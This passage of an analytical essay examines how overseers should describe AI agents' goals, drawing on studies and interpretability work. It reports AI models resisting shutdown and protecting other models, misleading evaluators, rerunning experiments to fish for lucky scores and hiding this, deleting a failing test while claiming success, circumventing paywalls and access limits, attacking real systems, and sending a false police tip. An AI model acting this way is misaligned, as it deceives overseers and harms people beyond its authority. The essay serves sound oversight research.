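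Fortune (2026) reports a related dispute about "peer preservation", in which models act to prevent the shutdown of other models. The University of California researchers who studied it suggest that models may be copying how people protect one another, may have a general aversion to harming other agents, or may be showing "something resembling AI solidarity". A general aversion to harm would also give a model a reason to protect a person or an animal under threat, whereas solidarity among AI systems would not. The researchers leave the question open, so "solidarity" is only one of several possible descriptions of the behaviour, although it is the most dramatic.

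### The chimpanzee problem

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make a more general criticism by comparing research on AI "scheming" (covertly pursuing goals that developers didn't intend) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. In a famous anecdote from that period, a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have signed for the water and the bird separately. Herbert Terrace, who led a later project with a chimpanzee called Nim, reviewed video recordings and found that many of Nim's signs copied what the teacher had just signed.

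Summerfield and colleagues think that researchers who study scheming risk repeating the mistakes of the ape researchers, who in their view attributed too many human traits to their animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. Summerfield and colleagues want scheming researchers to include proper control conditions and to be more careful with words that imply a mind.

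One answer is that a single striking case can still be useful. If a model has sabotaged its own shutdown once, we know that models can do this, and a developer may want to protect the off switch before anyone understands the motive. A Palisade researcher defended such existence proofs this way, but added that they aren't enough to explain why a model behaves as it does.

Another answer is that some of this research isn't anecdotal, since Palisade ran a very large number of trials and varied the prompts systematically. That meets the objection about anecdotes, but not the one about controls. More trials of the original experiment, in which shutdown came before the maths was finished, would have measured the rate of sabotage more precisely without showing whether the model's goal was to survive or to finish its maths. The 1,000 episodes in which shutdown came after the maths were better evidence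 on that question than any number of those trials would have been.

An agent's motive for keeping a machine running matters to someone who has to predict what the agent will do once its work is finished, or decide whether clearer instructions will solve the problem. Someone deciding whether the agent should be able to edit the shutdown script can ignore the motive, because the machine stays on either way.

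Reassuring descriptions need controls just as much as alarming ones like "it wants to survive." For example, "it only misunderstood the instructions" is a claim about what the model believed, and it should be tested.

### A hand in front of the camera

The best-known case of an overly charitable goal description involves a simulated robot. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents with a reward model fitted to people's choices between pairs of short video clips.

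OpenAI's account of the work mentions a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand instead moved between the camera and the ball, which made people who watched the clips think it was grasping the ball. "It grasps the ball" and "it makes the video look like a grasp" describe those clips equally well. People tend to prefer explanations that mention a purpose, but that doesn't help them choose here, because both descriptions mention one. A view from the side would show which is correct. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

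Training strengthened whatever movements people preferred to see, so the hand could have ended up in front of the camera without the agent representing the camera or people at all. The behavior therefore doesn't show that the robot was trying to fool people. The researchers could have tested this by moving the camera and letting the agent know where it was. An agent that aimed to look successful should then move its hand to block the new view, while one with only a habit would hover in the old place. OpenAI's account doesn't mention such a test, only the white lines.

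Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found a similar problem with language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, grew out of Christiano and colleagues' work. Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text or written a correct computer program. After the model was trained with RLHF, people were more likely to accept its answers, but the answers were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

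The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could tell whether "it has learned to answer correctly" or "it has learned to convince people" was the right description. The evaluators couldn't, and some of the faulty programs even passed tests the evaluators had written. The models are now old and the evaluators were short of time, so we can infer little about current systems from the figures, although an overseer who reviews an agent's work between other jobs is also short of time.

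### Research that wasn't

Agents now write reports on projects that run for days, and overseers have to take more of such a report on trust. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave two agents, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours each on graphics processors to invent a better way of training language models. The researchers compared the results with a method that humans had recently published and that neither agent had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after adjusting for how much Sol's method slowed training, and Fable 5's method didn't help.

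The agents' write-ups gave a better impression. When their ideas failed, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well. If a method has no effect and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, and anyone who sees only that run will think the method helped. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them at all. Both also presented their methods as newer than they were.

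An overseer who read only the write-ups would probably have said the agents had found a modest improvement. Owen and Bye call the behaviour probable reward hacking, meaning the agents raised their scores by a route the researchers hadn't intended. They say it is unclear how far this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. The logs count against simple confusion, since both agents recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training).

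In a further experiment, researchers could tell an agent beforehand that they will retrain its final method several times and count only the average score. Repeating runs to get a lucky score would then be pointless. An agent that wants to look successful or get a high score should stop doing it, while one that is confused about chance or reruns experiments out of habit should continue. The result would show whether better grading is likely to solve the problem, though it wouldn't distinguish every motive.

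In one case, the logs were enough to conclude that GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, had more likely remembered the human researchers' published method than invented its own. Its training data probably included their paper, and it searched the code for the method's abbreviation while working. Without this evidence, the result suggested invention, because the model achieved the highest score in the experiment and didn't mention the researchers' method.

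Weak results can also come from poor judgement. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents six days to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers, whose authors then reviewed the results. The agents did all of the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers. The reasons included poor judgement of what counts as publishable research and a tendency to drift from the instructions. An agent with poor judgement may overrate its results without trying to mislead anyone. The reviewers could recognise this because they had worked on the same questions for months, but most overseers give an agent a question because they haven't worked on it themselves.

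### Tests that pass and tasks that aren't done

*ImpossibleBench* showed that coding agents would pass tests that no honest solution could pass, but its tasks were artificial. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the research organisation Transluce, used a language model to search records of thousands of real coding sessions for "overselling", in which an agent makes its work sound more complete or better checked than it was.

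In one session, an agent had to update a set of integration tests, which check that parts of a program work together. It couldn't get one test to work, so it deleted that test. It mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, but in its report it told the user that the integration tests had been converted. Every remaining test could pass, and a user who read only the report would have thought the job was finished.

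Zhang found severe overselling, meaning that the misbehaviour was blatant or had serious consequences, in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public collection and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own staff. These rates exclude milder exaggeration. They don't show that coding agents generally try to deceive their users, because the judge found nothing that severe in about 98% of the public sessions. Relying on the agents' reports would also be a mistake, because someone who runs 100 sessions at the public rate has an 84% chance of at least one severe case, if sessions are independent.

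At least three descriptions of the agent fit the deleted test. The agent may have forgotten the deletion by the time it wrote the report, it may write cheerful summaries out of habit, or it may pursue the appearance of success. Forgetting is unlikely, because the agent mentioned the deletion in its reasoning just before writing the summary. To distinguish the other two, the user could ask the agent whether it had deleted any tests. An agent with a habit of cheerful summaries should say yes, while one that wants to look successful has a reason to play down the deletion. Zhang worked from records of finished sessions, so it was too late to ask.

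Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* favours the third description, which it calls "apparent success seeking". The essay also reports that models seem to barely try on tasks whose results are very hard to check, such as conceptual writing. An agent that cares about looking successful might well behave like this, since effort that nobody can verify doesn't make it look more successful. But the essay suggests that the lack of effort has partly separate causes, and the observation comes from one researcher's experience, not a measurement. Researchers could test the idea by giving an agent the same task twice and changing only what they tell it about how closely somebody will check the result.

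The essay also finds that Anthropic's models behave worse in practice than the company's reports suggest. Hsu and Arnesen found the reverse, that models behave better in real use than in safety evaluations. Both findings can be right, because Hsu and Arnesen studied whether agents respect warnings and restrictions, while the essay is mostly about whether agents are honest about ordinary work. An agent could respect restrictions and still be careless about honesty, so an overseer shouldn't infer either from the other.

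### Four glitches or one pattern?

An overseer can also describe each of an agent's actions correctly and still miss what connects them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts what its models did on real websites into four categories. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

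Each of these could look like a separate glitch. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* reports that Claude requested a token to query a dashboard of vote totals that the state of Georgia normally charges for. An engineer might treat this as a problem with the dashboard, the shortened links as a gap in the fetching tool, and the commands on the server as a security flaw. All three diagnoses could be correct, and all three problems would be worth fixing, but the diagnoses don't help predict what Claude will do when it meets a different obstacle, such as a daily download limit.

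A higher-level description does. Anthropic found that in most of the cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which suggests that it completes tasks despite obstacles. Some people might go further and say that it resists control. The three descriptions lead to different expectations:

| Situation | If it malfunctions | If it completes tasks despite obstacles | If it resists control |
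| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A restriction blocks its task | Makes errors that may not help with the task | Looks for another route | Looks for another route |
| A restriction has nothing to do with its task | Sometimes breaks it anyway | Leaves it alone | Tries to get around it |
| It learns that nobody has authorised the route | Shows no consistent change | Often stops, if it takes permission to be part of the task | Carries on |

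Most of the October cases belong in the first row, where the last two descriptions agree. The workarounds served the task, which is evidence against a random malfunction but doesn't show that Claude resists control.

It is also unclear how strong the pattern is. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic did not say how many incidents it found, how many records it reviewed or in what share of runs the behaviour appeared. The company was searching for cases in which a model had done something unintended, so it would not have counted runs in which Claude met a restriction and stopped. "Mostly worked around restrictions" therefore describes only the incidents, and could be accurate even if Claude stopped at a restriction in 999 cases out of 1,000.

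### Changing the evidence in front of the agent

For some earlier and more serious incidents, Anthropic did test which description was right. Four Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. They had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July 2026 Anthropic described the incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. In September it concluded that this description had been too generous, and that it should not have relied on Claude's statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

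The company changed its mind partly because of an experiment much like moving the coin in CoinRun. It restarted the models from points in the original records, edited the evidence they saw and checked whether their actions changed. If a model had attacked only because it wrongly believed its targets were simulated, it should have stopped when given better evidence.

Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. In the reruns, clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same computer outputs without the preceding work, were much more likely to recognise them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the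 evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless about the consequences.

"It made an honest mistake" is therefore too charitable a description of Mythos 5, but "it doesn't care whether it does real damage" is too harsh, because the model did eventually stop.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different error. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. This result (last row of the table) favours "completes tasks despite obstacles" over "resists control". Anthropic's finding that none of the models pursued a goal beyond the exercise, and that some tried to abandon it, does too.

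A third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the internet was real. In most reruns it carried on attacking, so its restraint may have been luck. Someone who saw only the original run might conclude that the model respects limits once it knows about them.

We can't directly apply these results to the October cases, which Anthropic considers much less severe. The models in the cybersecurity exercises had instructions to attack something and ran without some of their usual safeguards. Still, the same method would suit the milder cases. Anthropic could restart Claude just before it requests the token for the Georgia data and add a notice that only paying customers may use the dashboard. In another version, Anthropic could provide the same figures for free elsewhere. If the model's only goal is to complete its task, it should accept the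 free figures.

One of the October incidents doesn't fit the pattern well, because there was apparently no restriction to work around. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," and left the name and contact fields empty. "It fills in the form in front of it" may be a better description than one about obstacles, and a much better one than "it wanted to mislead the police". Anthropic could test this by giving the model harmless forms that also ask for things it can't know, such as a review of a restaurant it has never visited. If it invents answers there too, it was probably just filling in a form when it sent the tip.

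## What a model's internals reveal about its goals

Researchers can learn what a model's behaviour depends on by changing its input and running it again, but this doesn't tell them whether anything inside the model represents the outcome it seems to pursue. A coding agent that gets its tests to pass in every situation anyone has tried could have an internal representation of that goal or a very large set of habits. Researchers can also look for such a representation directly, because they can record and change the numbers inside a neural network while it runs.

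### What would count as finding a goal

Each layer of a network turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called its *activations*. Three kinds of evidence together would make a good case that a pattern of activations represents a goal. First, researchers can *decode* the outcome the agent is pursuing, which means working it out from the activations. Second, when they change the pattern to represent a different outcome, the agent pursues that one instead. Third, the pattern plays the same role in situations that otherwise have little in common.

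Decoding is usually the easiest of these and provides the weakest evidence. Suppose researchers can tell from the activations of the shop's coding agent whether the tests are passing. The agent has just read the log, so its activations would contain that information even if it had no effect on the next action. If the researchers replace the activations with those from a failing run and the agent starts looking for a fix, the information does affect its actions. If this also works in other projects, with test programs that are new to the agent, it becomes more plausible that the agent represents a goal than that it follows a list of habits.

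It is still easy to mistake a belief for a goal. A mouse that fears cheese has to track it as carefully as a hungry mouse does, and changing where either mouse thinks the cheese is would change its route. A pattern that represents the cheese's location is therefore only part of a represented goal, which also includes whatever makes the mouse approach the cheese rather than run away.

### How probes work

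A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations. A linear probe gives each possible answer k a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations g₁, g₂ and so on, and picks the answer with the highest score:

score of k = w_k1 × g₁ + w_k2 × g₂ + …

A non-linear probe has at least one extra layer, so it can also use interactions between activations. For example, suppose two activations are each +1 or −1, and the goal is on the left if they have the same sign and on the right if they don't. No weighted sum separates these cases, but a probe that can multiply the two activations gets the answer right every time.

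A more powerful probe may compute the answer itself. For example, a large enough probe given a picture of a maze could learn to find the shortest route, and its success would not be evidence about the agent. Researchers can check for this by training the same kind of probe on the agent's raw input. If that probe does just as well, the agent need not have computed the answer.

### The useless key

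*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines probes with behavioural tests. The agent, a fairly small OpenAI language model called GPT-OSS-20B, received a grid as text, with 7 to 15 squares on each side, and chose one move at a time towards a goal square. It made more mistakes when grids were larger or had more walls. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and goal, made no significant difference, so a description like "it moves right" can't explain its success.

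The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key.

"It wants the key" fits these results poorly, because the model left the useless key alone in 83% of runs, though it could evidently fetch a key whenever it needed one. "It errs" is better, but incomplete. About 97% of the model's moves were optimal, so it made rather few mistakes, of which 75% led towards the key. Random mistakes would also often lead there, because about half of all moves in an open grid bring the agent closer to any given square, but 75% is probably more than chance would produce. When the researchers offered two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model picked up the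 key in 67% of runs. We would expect roughly half from a model indifferent to keys, unless it preferred that side for another reason.

That leaves "it follows a habit about keys", which is close to what the researchers suggest. They think the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competes with the instructions.

The prompt may also have contributed. It explained how keys open doors, stressed that the model must pick up the key before opening a door, and showed an example grid with both. The model may therefore sometimes have expected a door that wasn't there. If the prompt said that the grid had no door, a model with this misunderstanding should ignore the key. If the prompt instead gave the key an invented name but kept the explanation, a model that fetched keys out of a habit from games should ignore it, while one that expected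 a door should still fetch it.

### A blurred map and part of a plan

The researchers also trained probes to identify what was in each square of an ordinary grid without keys. Non-linear probes were right about 70% of the time. On 11-by-11 grids, the non-linear probe was right 76% of the time and a linear one only 39%, which suggests that the model stores the layout in a form that a weighted sum can't easily recover. The decoded map usually labelled the goal's true square correctly, but it also labelled several neighbouring squares as the goal. The probe's best estimate of the goal's position was less than two squares off on average, even in the largest grids.

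An agent with a faulty map can make a wrong move while doing its best to reach the goal. To see how often this happened, the researchers compared the model's moves with the best moves on its decoded map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were correct on the decoded map.

This is some evidence that the model was pursuing the goal with imperfect information, but it's weaker than it looks. One or two of the four possible moves are usually best on any map, so a random move would be right 25% to 50% of the time. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did (about 87% versus 83%), so some of the map's errors probably came from the probe rather than the model.

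Other probes tried to decode the model's next ten moves all at once. The best of them predicted the next move correctly 42% of the time from activations recorded before the model began its written reasoning, and 66% of the time from activations recorded afterwards. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7% of cases. Random guessing would do so in 0.1% of cases, but guessing that the model would head for the goal would also beat that. The map's accuracy, by contrast, fell from about 75% before the reasoning to 60% afterwards. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's focus from the overall layout to the next action.

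The interventions were less successful. The researchers took activations from a run in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else and inserted them into the original run. Doing this one layer at a time didn't change the model's move in any of 456 attempts. Replacing the activations in every layer did change it, at some positions in the text. But doing that for the whole grid is much like showing the model a different grid, so it doesn't show that the model uses what the probes decoded. We know that GPT-OSS-20B contains information about where the goal is, but we don't yet know which part of the model makes it move there.

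### Moving the cheese inside the network

An older and simpler agent was easier to redirect. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of the mice that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese near the top right corner. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, and it reached the cheese in 71% of them. Three measures of distance predicted its choice 82% of the time. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for how far it had to walk. Neither a goal of reaching the cheese nor a goal of reaching the corner explains these choices on its own, and Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals that depend on context.

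About halfway through the network, the researchers found 128 grids of activations, each a rough map of the maze. In eleven of them, activations were high where the cheese was. To remove the influence of the real cheese, the researchers replaced these eleven grids with those from another maze. When the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, the mouse's most likely move changed in 40% of cases. When it was in the same place, the move changed in only 11%.

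They could also steer the mouse by raising just one of 32,768 activations, which often made it ignore the real cheese and go to the matching part of the maze. This didn't work for every location, and it worked less well the further the target was from the mouse's usual path to the corner. Editing all eleven grids worked slightly better. Moving the cheese itself worked best, so other parts of the network must also represent its location.

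These experiments include both decoding and a successful intervention, across many mazes. But the researchers may have changed what the mouse perceived rather than what it wanted. They calculated a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with cheese in the maze and without it. Subtracting the vector made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, often as if it couldn't see any. Adding it had no effect. If the vector controlled how much the mouse wanted cheese, adding it should have made the mouse more likely to go for it, at least in mazes where it would otherwise have gone to the corner.

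### Plans in a box-pushing game

Later work found something closer to planning. In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets, and one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that played the game well without being given a model of it to try out moves in. Its skill could have come from planning or from a complicated set of rules of thumb.

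For each square, the researchers trained linear probes to predict whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Other probes predicted the agent's own steps. Both kinds did far better than probes trained on the raw picture of the board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In one example, the agent first planned an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one before moving. By altering these internal plans, the researchers could steer the agent into making and carrying out different ones.

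The last step matters most, because a probe that predicts future moves could be detecting a by-product of habits that will produce those moves anyway. If the agent acts on an altered plan, it is using the plan. "It is going to push this box onto that target" therefore describes something inside the agent as well as its behaviour. It is less clear that the agent represents getting boxes onto targets as its goal, because doing so also earned it reward in training.

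### What a heatmap seems to show

Looking inside a network may not settle arguments about goals, despite the examples of the mouse and the Sokoban agent. One case is the use of saliency maps to explain agents that play Atari games. A *saliency map* is a heatmap that shows which parts of an image most affect a network's output. Researchers typically make one by blurring or masking small areas and recording how much the output changes. Reading the bright areas as what the agent is paying attention to, and then guessing why, can be misleading.

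Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers about reinforcement learning agents. Forty of them explained what the agent had learned, but only three came with a further test. One claim, which seems hard to disprove by experiment, was that an agent had noticed a diver, "misunderstood" it as an enemy and shot at it.

Atrey and colleagues tested three such stories:

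| What the heatmap showed | The story | What happened in the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In Breakout, a gap in the wall of bricks lit up | The agent aims the ball at the gap | When the researchers moved or mirrored the bricks, the new gap didn't light up in the same way |
| In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score lit up | The agent uses the score to find its way | Changing the score harmed play to different degrees, but the heatmap stayed almost the same |
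| In Amidar, nearby enemies seemed to light up | The agent watches for enemies close to it | Moving enemies nearer or further away made almost no difference |

These tests show that the heatmaps were poor evidence, but some of the explanations based on them may still be true. The Breakout agent may aim at gaps, and researchers could check by moving the gap and recording where the agent sends the ball. "It aims at the gap" is a high-level description that comes naturally to people who know the game, and a bright patch over the gap makes it feel confirmed. Even experts made the mistake of treating these patches as confirmation.

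### Searching for a behaviour nobody has named

An overseer who audits a language model may have no idea what to look for, unlike the researchers who studied the mouse, who knew to look for cheese. To measure how well audits work, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built models with hidden behaviours and had an AI investigator try to identify those behaviours (*AuditBench*, 2026). They took several of their methods from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025).

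Sheshadri and colleagues planted, across 56 models, 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They trained some models on example conversations and others on documents that described the behaviour, then trained all of them not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could question a model at length before making ten guesses. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

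The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58% by having another model write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. Tools that read or changed activations helped less. They raised the average from 40% to 47% for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, but made almost no difference for models that had learned from conversations. One tool, meant to push models towards honesty, reduced the overall success rate to 22%.

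These rates depend partly on the investigator, which sometimes had useful evidence but couldn't tell it from noise or didn't turn it into a guess. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same tools, so the rates don't show the limits of what activations can reveal.

Models that learned a behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that learned it from examples. This may be because the investigator also had to describe the behaviour in words. A model trained only on examples may learn to flatter people without having anything inside it that corresponds to the description "it flatters people".

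### One objective or several habits?

Even a successful audit may not establish whether a model has a hidden objective. Suppose an investigator finds that a model flatters its users, defers to their opinions and encourages them to become attached to it. *AuditBench* includes all three behaviours, though in separate models. A single objective, to be liked by users, would explain all three, but so would three separate habits that developers happened to reward.

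If the model has the single objective of being liked, it should stop complimenting a user who says that compliments are irritating, while a model with a habit of flattery may well continue. It should also do things that nobody has seen yet, such as hiding bad news from users. If it does none of this, the overseer can describe three habits instead without losing any information.

Examining the model's internals could also help. If the same activations were involved in all three behaviours, and suppressing them weakened all three, that would be evidence for a single objective. But those activations might only represent something the behaviours have in common, such as the fact that the model is talking to a person. Researchers would also have to check that suppressing them didn't just make the model worse at conversation. *AuditBench* can't show which of the two descriptions is right because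 it planted one behaviour in each model and tested only whether the investigator could name it.

### Who chooses the level?

A more general objection is that a probe can only detect what its designer thought to test for. In the grid experiment, the probes classified each square as agent, goal, wall, open space or padding, so they could not have shown that the model represented a key as something to reach. Bush and colleagues also chose in advance which facts about each square to look for. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that people who probe for intentional behaviour will naturally find it.

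A probe's label can also be wrong in the same way as a goal description. A probe labelled "cheese" may detect yellow things if all the cheese in its training data is yellow, or corners if the cheese is always in the corner. The researcher has to vary these features separately, as Langosco and colleagues did when they tested the agents' behaviour.

Interventions answer part of the objection. If Bush and colleagues had chosen facts that played no part in the agent's decisions, changing them shouldn't have steered it. But a successful intervention doesn't show which level or breadth of description is right. Making the mouse act as if there were cheese in another square fits "it seeks cheese" and "it seeks yellow things" equally well.

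Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that goals are stored in a form that probes could find, because two systems can pursue the same goal by entirely different internal means. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. From this they conclude that goals aren't directly encoded.

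That conclusion is too strong. The experiment searched the weights of many separately trained networks for a shared code. Bush and colleagues found plans in the activations of a single agent, which doesn't require other agents to store plans in the same way. The result is a good reason not to expect a probe built for one model to work on the next. Rajcic and Søgaard's other argument is harder to answer. A mouse searching for cheese may only be aware of looking for something yellow, so its goal depends partly on its surroundings. An overseer who examined only the mouse's brain might not discover that the goal was cheese.

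### Where the work stands in late 2026

Anthropic's newer "J-lens" reads out concepts that a language model represents in its middle layers, without researchers having to train a probe for each one. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Researchers still have to interpret the results, because a word the lens finds could be left over from the prompt. But if "door" appeared in GPT-OSS-20B's middle layers mostly in the runs where the model fetched the useless key, that would suggest it expected a door.

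Two of the largest teams in the field have also lowered their ambitions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes how their team at Google DeepMind shifted from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks towards solving practical safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announces a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had aimed to understand fully how neural networks work, but now concentrates on research that could improve safety within about 18 months and on describing what models are thinking "at different levels of abstraction".

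Reading what models write is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

Such monitors are more useful for finding a problem than for ruling one out. Nanda, quoted in *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026), is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment but thinks that failing to find any "tells us little". If a monitor shows that the shop's agent was thinking about how to hide a deleted test, the overseer has a good reason to check the files, but the overseer should probably check them even if the monitor shows nothing.

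## Rules for choosing the level of description

An overseer often has to rely on a description of an agent before anyone knows what its goal is, or whether it has one. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers have proposed rules that could guide the choice of description, though most of them were thinking about animals or about causes in general. These rules are easiest to compare on agents that researchers have already tested, such as the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, the language agent that fetched a useless key, and the model that kept working after a shutdown warning.

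### The most prediction for the fewest words

Dennett's account of real patterns suggests choosing the description of an agent's behaviour that is shortest when its list of exceptions is included. A clause is worth adding only if it shortens that list by more than the clause's own length, so the rule discourages both vague goals and long lists of habits.

For example, *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, reports that its standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The first figure alone is weak evidence that the coin mattered to the standard agent, because even an agent that ignores coins will run into some of them. Langosco and colleagues also found that their agent missed the coin less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible. Perhaps, then, the description should be "it moves right, and coins attract it slightly".

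Suppose the extra clause costs 30 bits, about what it takes to pick one phrase out of a billion. If the coin accounts for the whole difference between 55.50% and 59.13%, the clause saves this much per level:

0.5913 × log₂(0.5913 / 0.5550) + 0.4087 × log₂(0.4087 / 0.4450) ≈ 0.004 bits

The clause would be worth including only after about 7,700 levels. Until then, "it moves right" is the better description. The clause may also be false, since *CoinRun* suggests that the trained agent may simply have been better at avoiding monsters and lava.

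One problem with this rule is that a description's length depends on vocabulary. "It prefers colour to shape" is short in English and "it goes to whatever stands out in the green image" is long, but the longer description was more accurate for some of the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained. With enough data, the difference in length stops mattering, but overseers usually have little data. The rule also gives harmless and disastrous exceptions the same weight, so an agent that deletes a customer database once in 10,000 tasks would still be described as "an agent that fixes bugs".

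### The lowest description that suffices

In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that nobody should attribute an action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. Fitzpatrick's *Against Morgan's Canon* describes one of Morgan's own examples, a dog that learns to open a latched gate with its nose. Morgan's contemporaries were inclined to say that the dog understood the latch, but it could have learned by trial and error. Morgan was ranking mental processes rather than descriptions of an act, so his canon has to be adapted somewhat for trained agents. An overseer who followed it would attribute a habit ("it moves right") rather than a goal ("it wants the coin") whenever the habit accounted for the evidence.

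The best argument for the canon is that people so easily see goals and reasoning that aren't there. Heider and Simmel's viewers saw a drama in moving shapes. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was responding to small movements his questioners didn't know they were making. Some defenders add that simple learning is common among animals and sophisticated reasoning is rare, so the lower explanation is more likely from the start. A similar argument applies to trained agents, because training can certainly produce habits, and researchers have found represented goals or plans in only a few systems.

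Fitzpatrick accepts that such background knowledge can favour a lower explanation in a particular case, but not that it justifies a rule for every case. Some researchers use the canon to conclude that the lower explanation is true merely because they lack evidence for the higher one. Others only withhold belief from the higher explanation. That is more reasonable, but it still demands extra evidence from one side only, and researchers have also erred by favouring lower explanations. For much of the twentieth century, many psychologists assumed that conditioning explained all animal behaviour. When Karl von Frisch began to study honeybees, he could have explained their foraging by supposing that they followed the scent of returning bees. If he had accepted that explanation, he might never have discovered that bees use a dance to tell others where to find food.

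*Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* uses "anthropectomy" to mean withholding human qualities from animals, and classes Morgan's canon as a principle of that kind. The canon is also hard to defend on grounds of simplicity. Morgan himself thought it was often simpler to explain an animal's behaviour the way we explain a person's, and saying that a trained agent "wants the tests to pass" is simpler than listing forty habits.

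Fitzpatrick would replace the canon with Evidentialism, his principle that we should endorse no explanation until the evidence favours it over its rivals, whether they are higher-level or lower-level. This seems right as a rule for belief. The claim that an agent is only following a habit needs evidence as much as the claim that it is scheming, and an overseer who assumes habit by default may stop testing too early. But Evidentialism doesn't help someone who must approve or reject an agent's work before the evidence is in.

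### What made the difference

The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon, Sophie, who has learned to peck only at red things. She sees a scarlet target and pecks at it. According to *Proportionality* (2021), Yablo thinks it is at least better to say that she pecked because the target was red than because it was scarlet. "Scarlet" is too specific, since it leaves out that she would have pecked at any other shade of red.

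Yablo, in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, says that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, meaning that it includes everything the effect required and nothing more. To make this precise, he says that x *screens off* y from an effect if the effect would still have happened had x occurred without y. In his example, Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red things, pecks at a scarlet target. She would still have pecked if the target had been a different shade of red, so its redness screens off its scarletness. She wouldn't have pecked if it had been another colour, so "because it was coloured" is too general an explanation.

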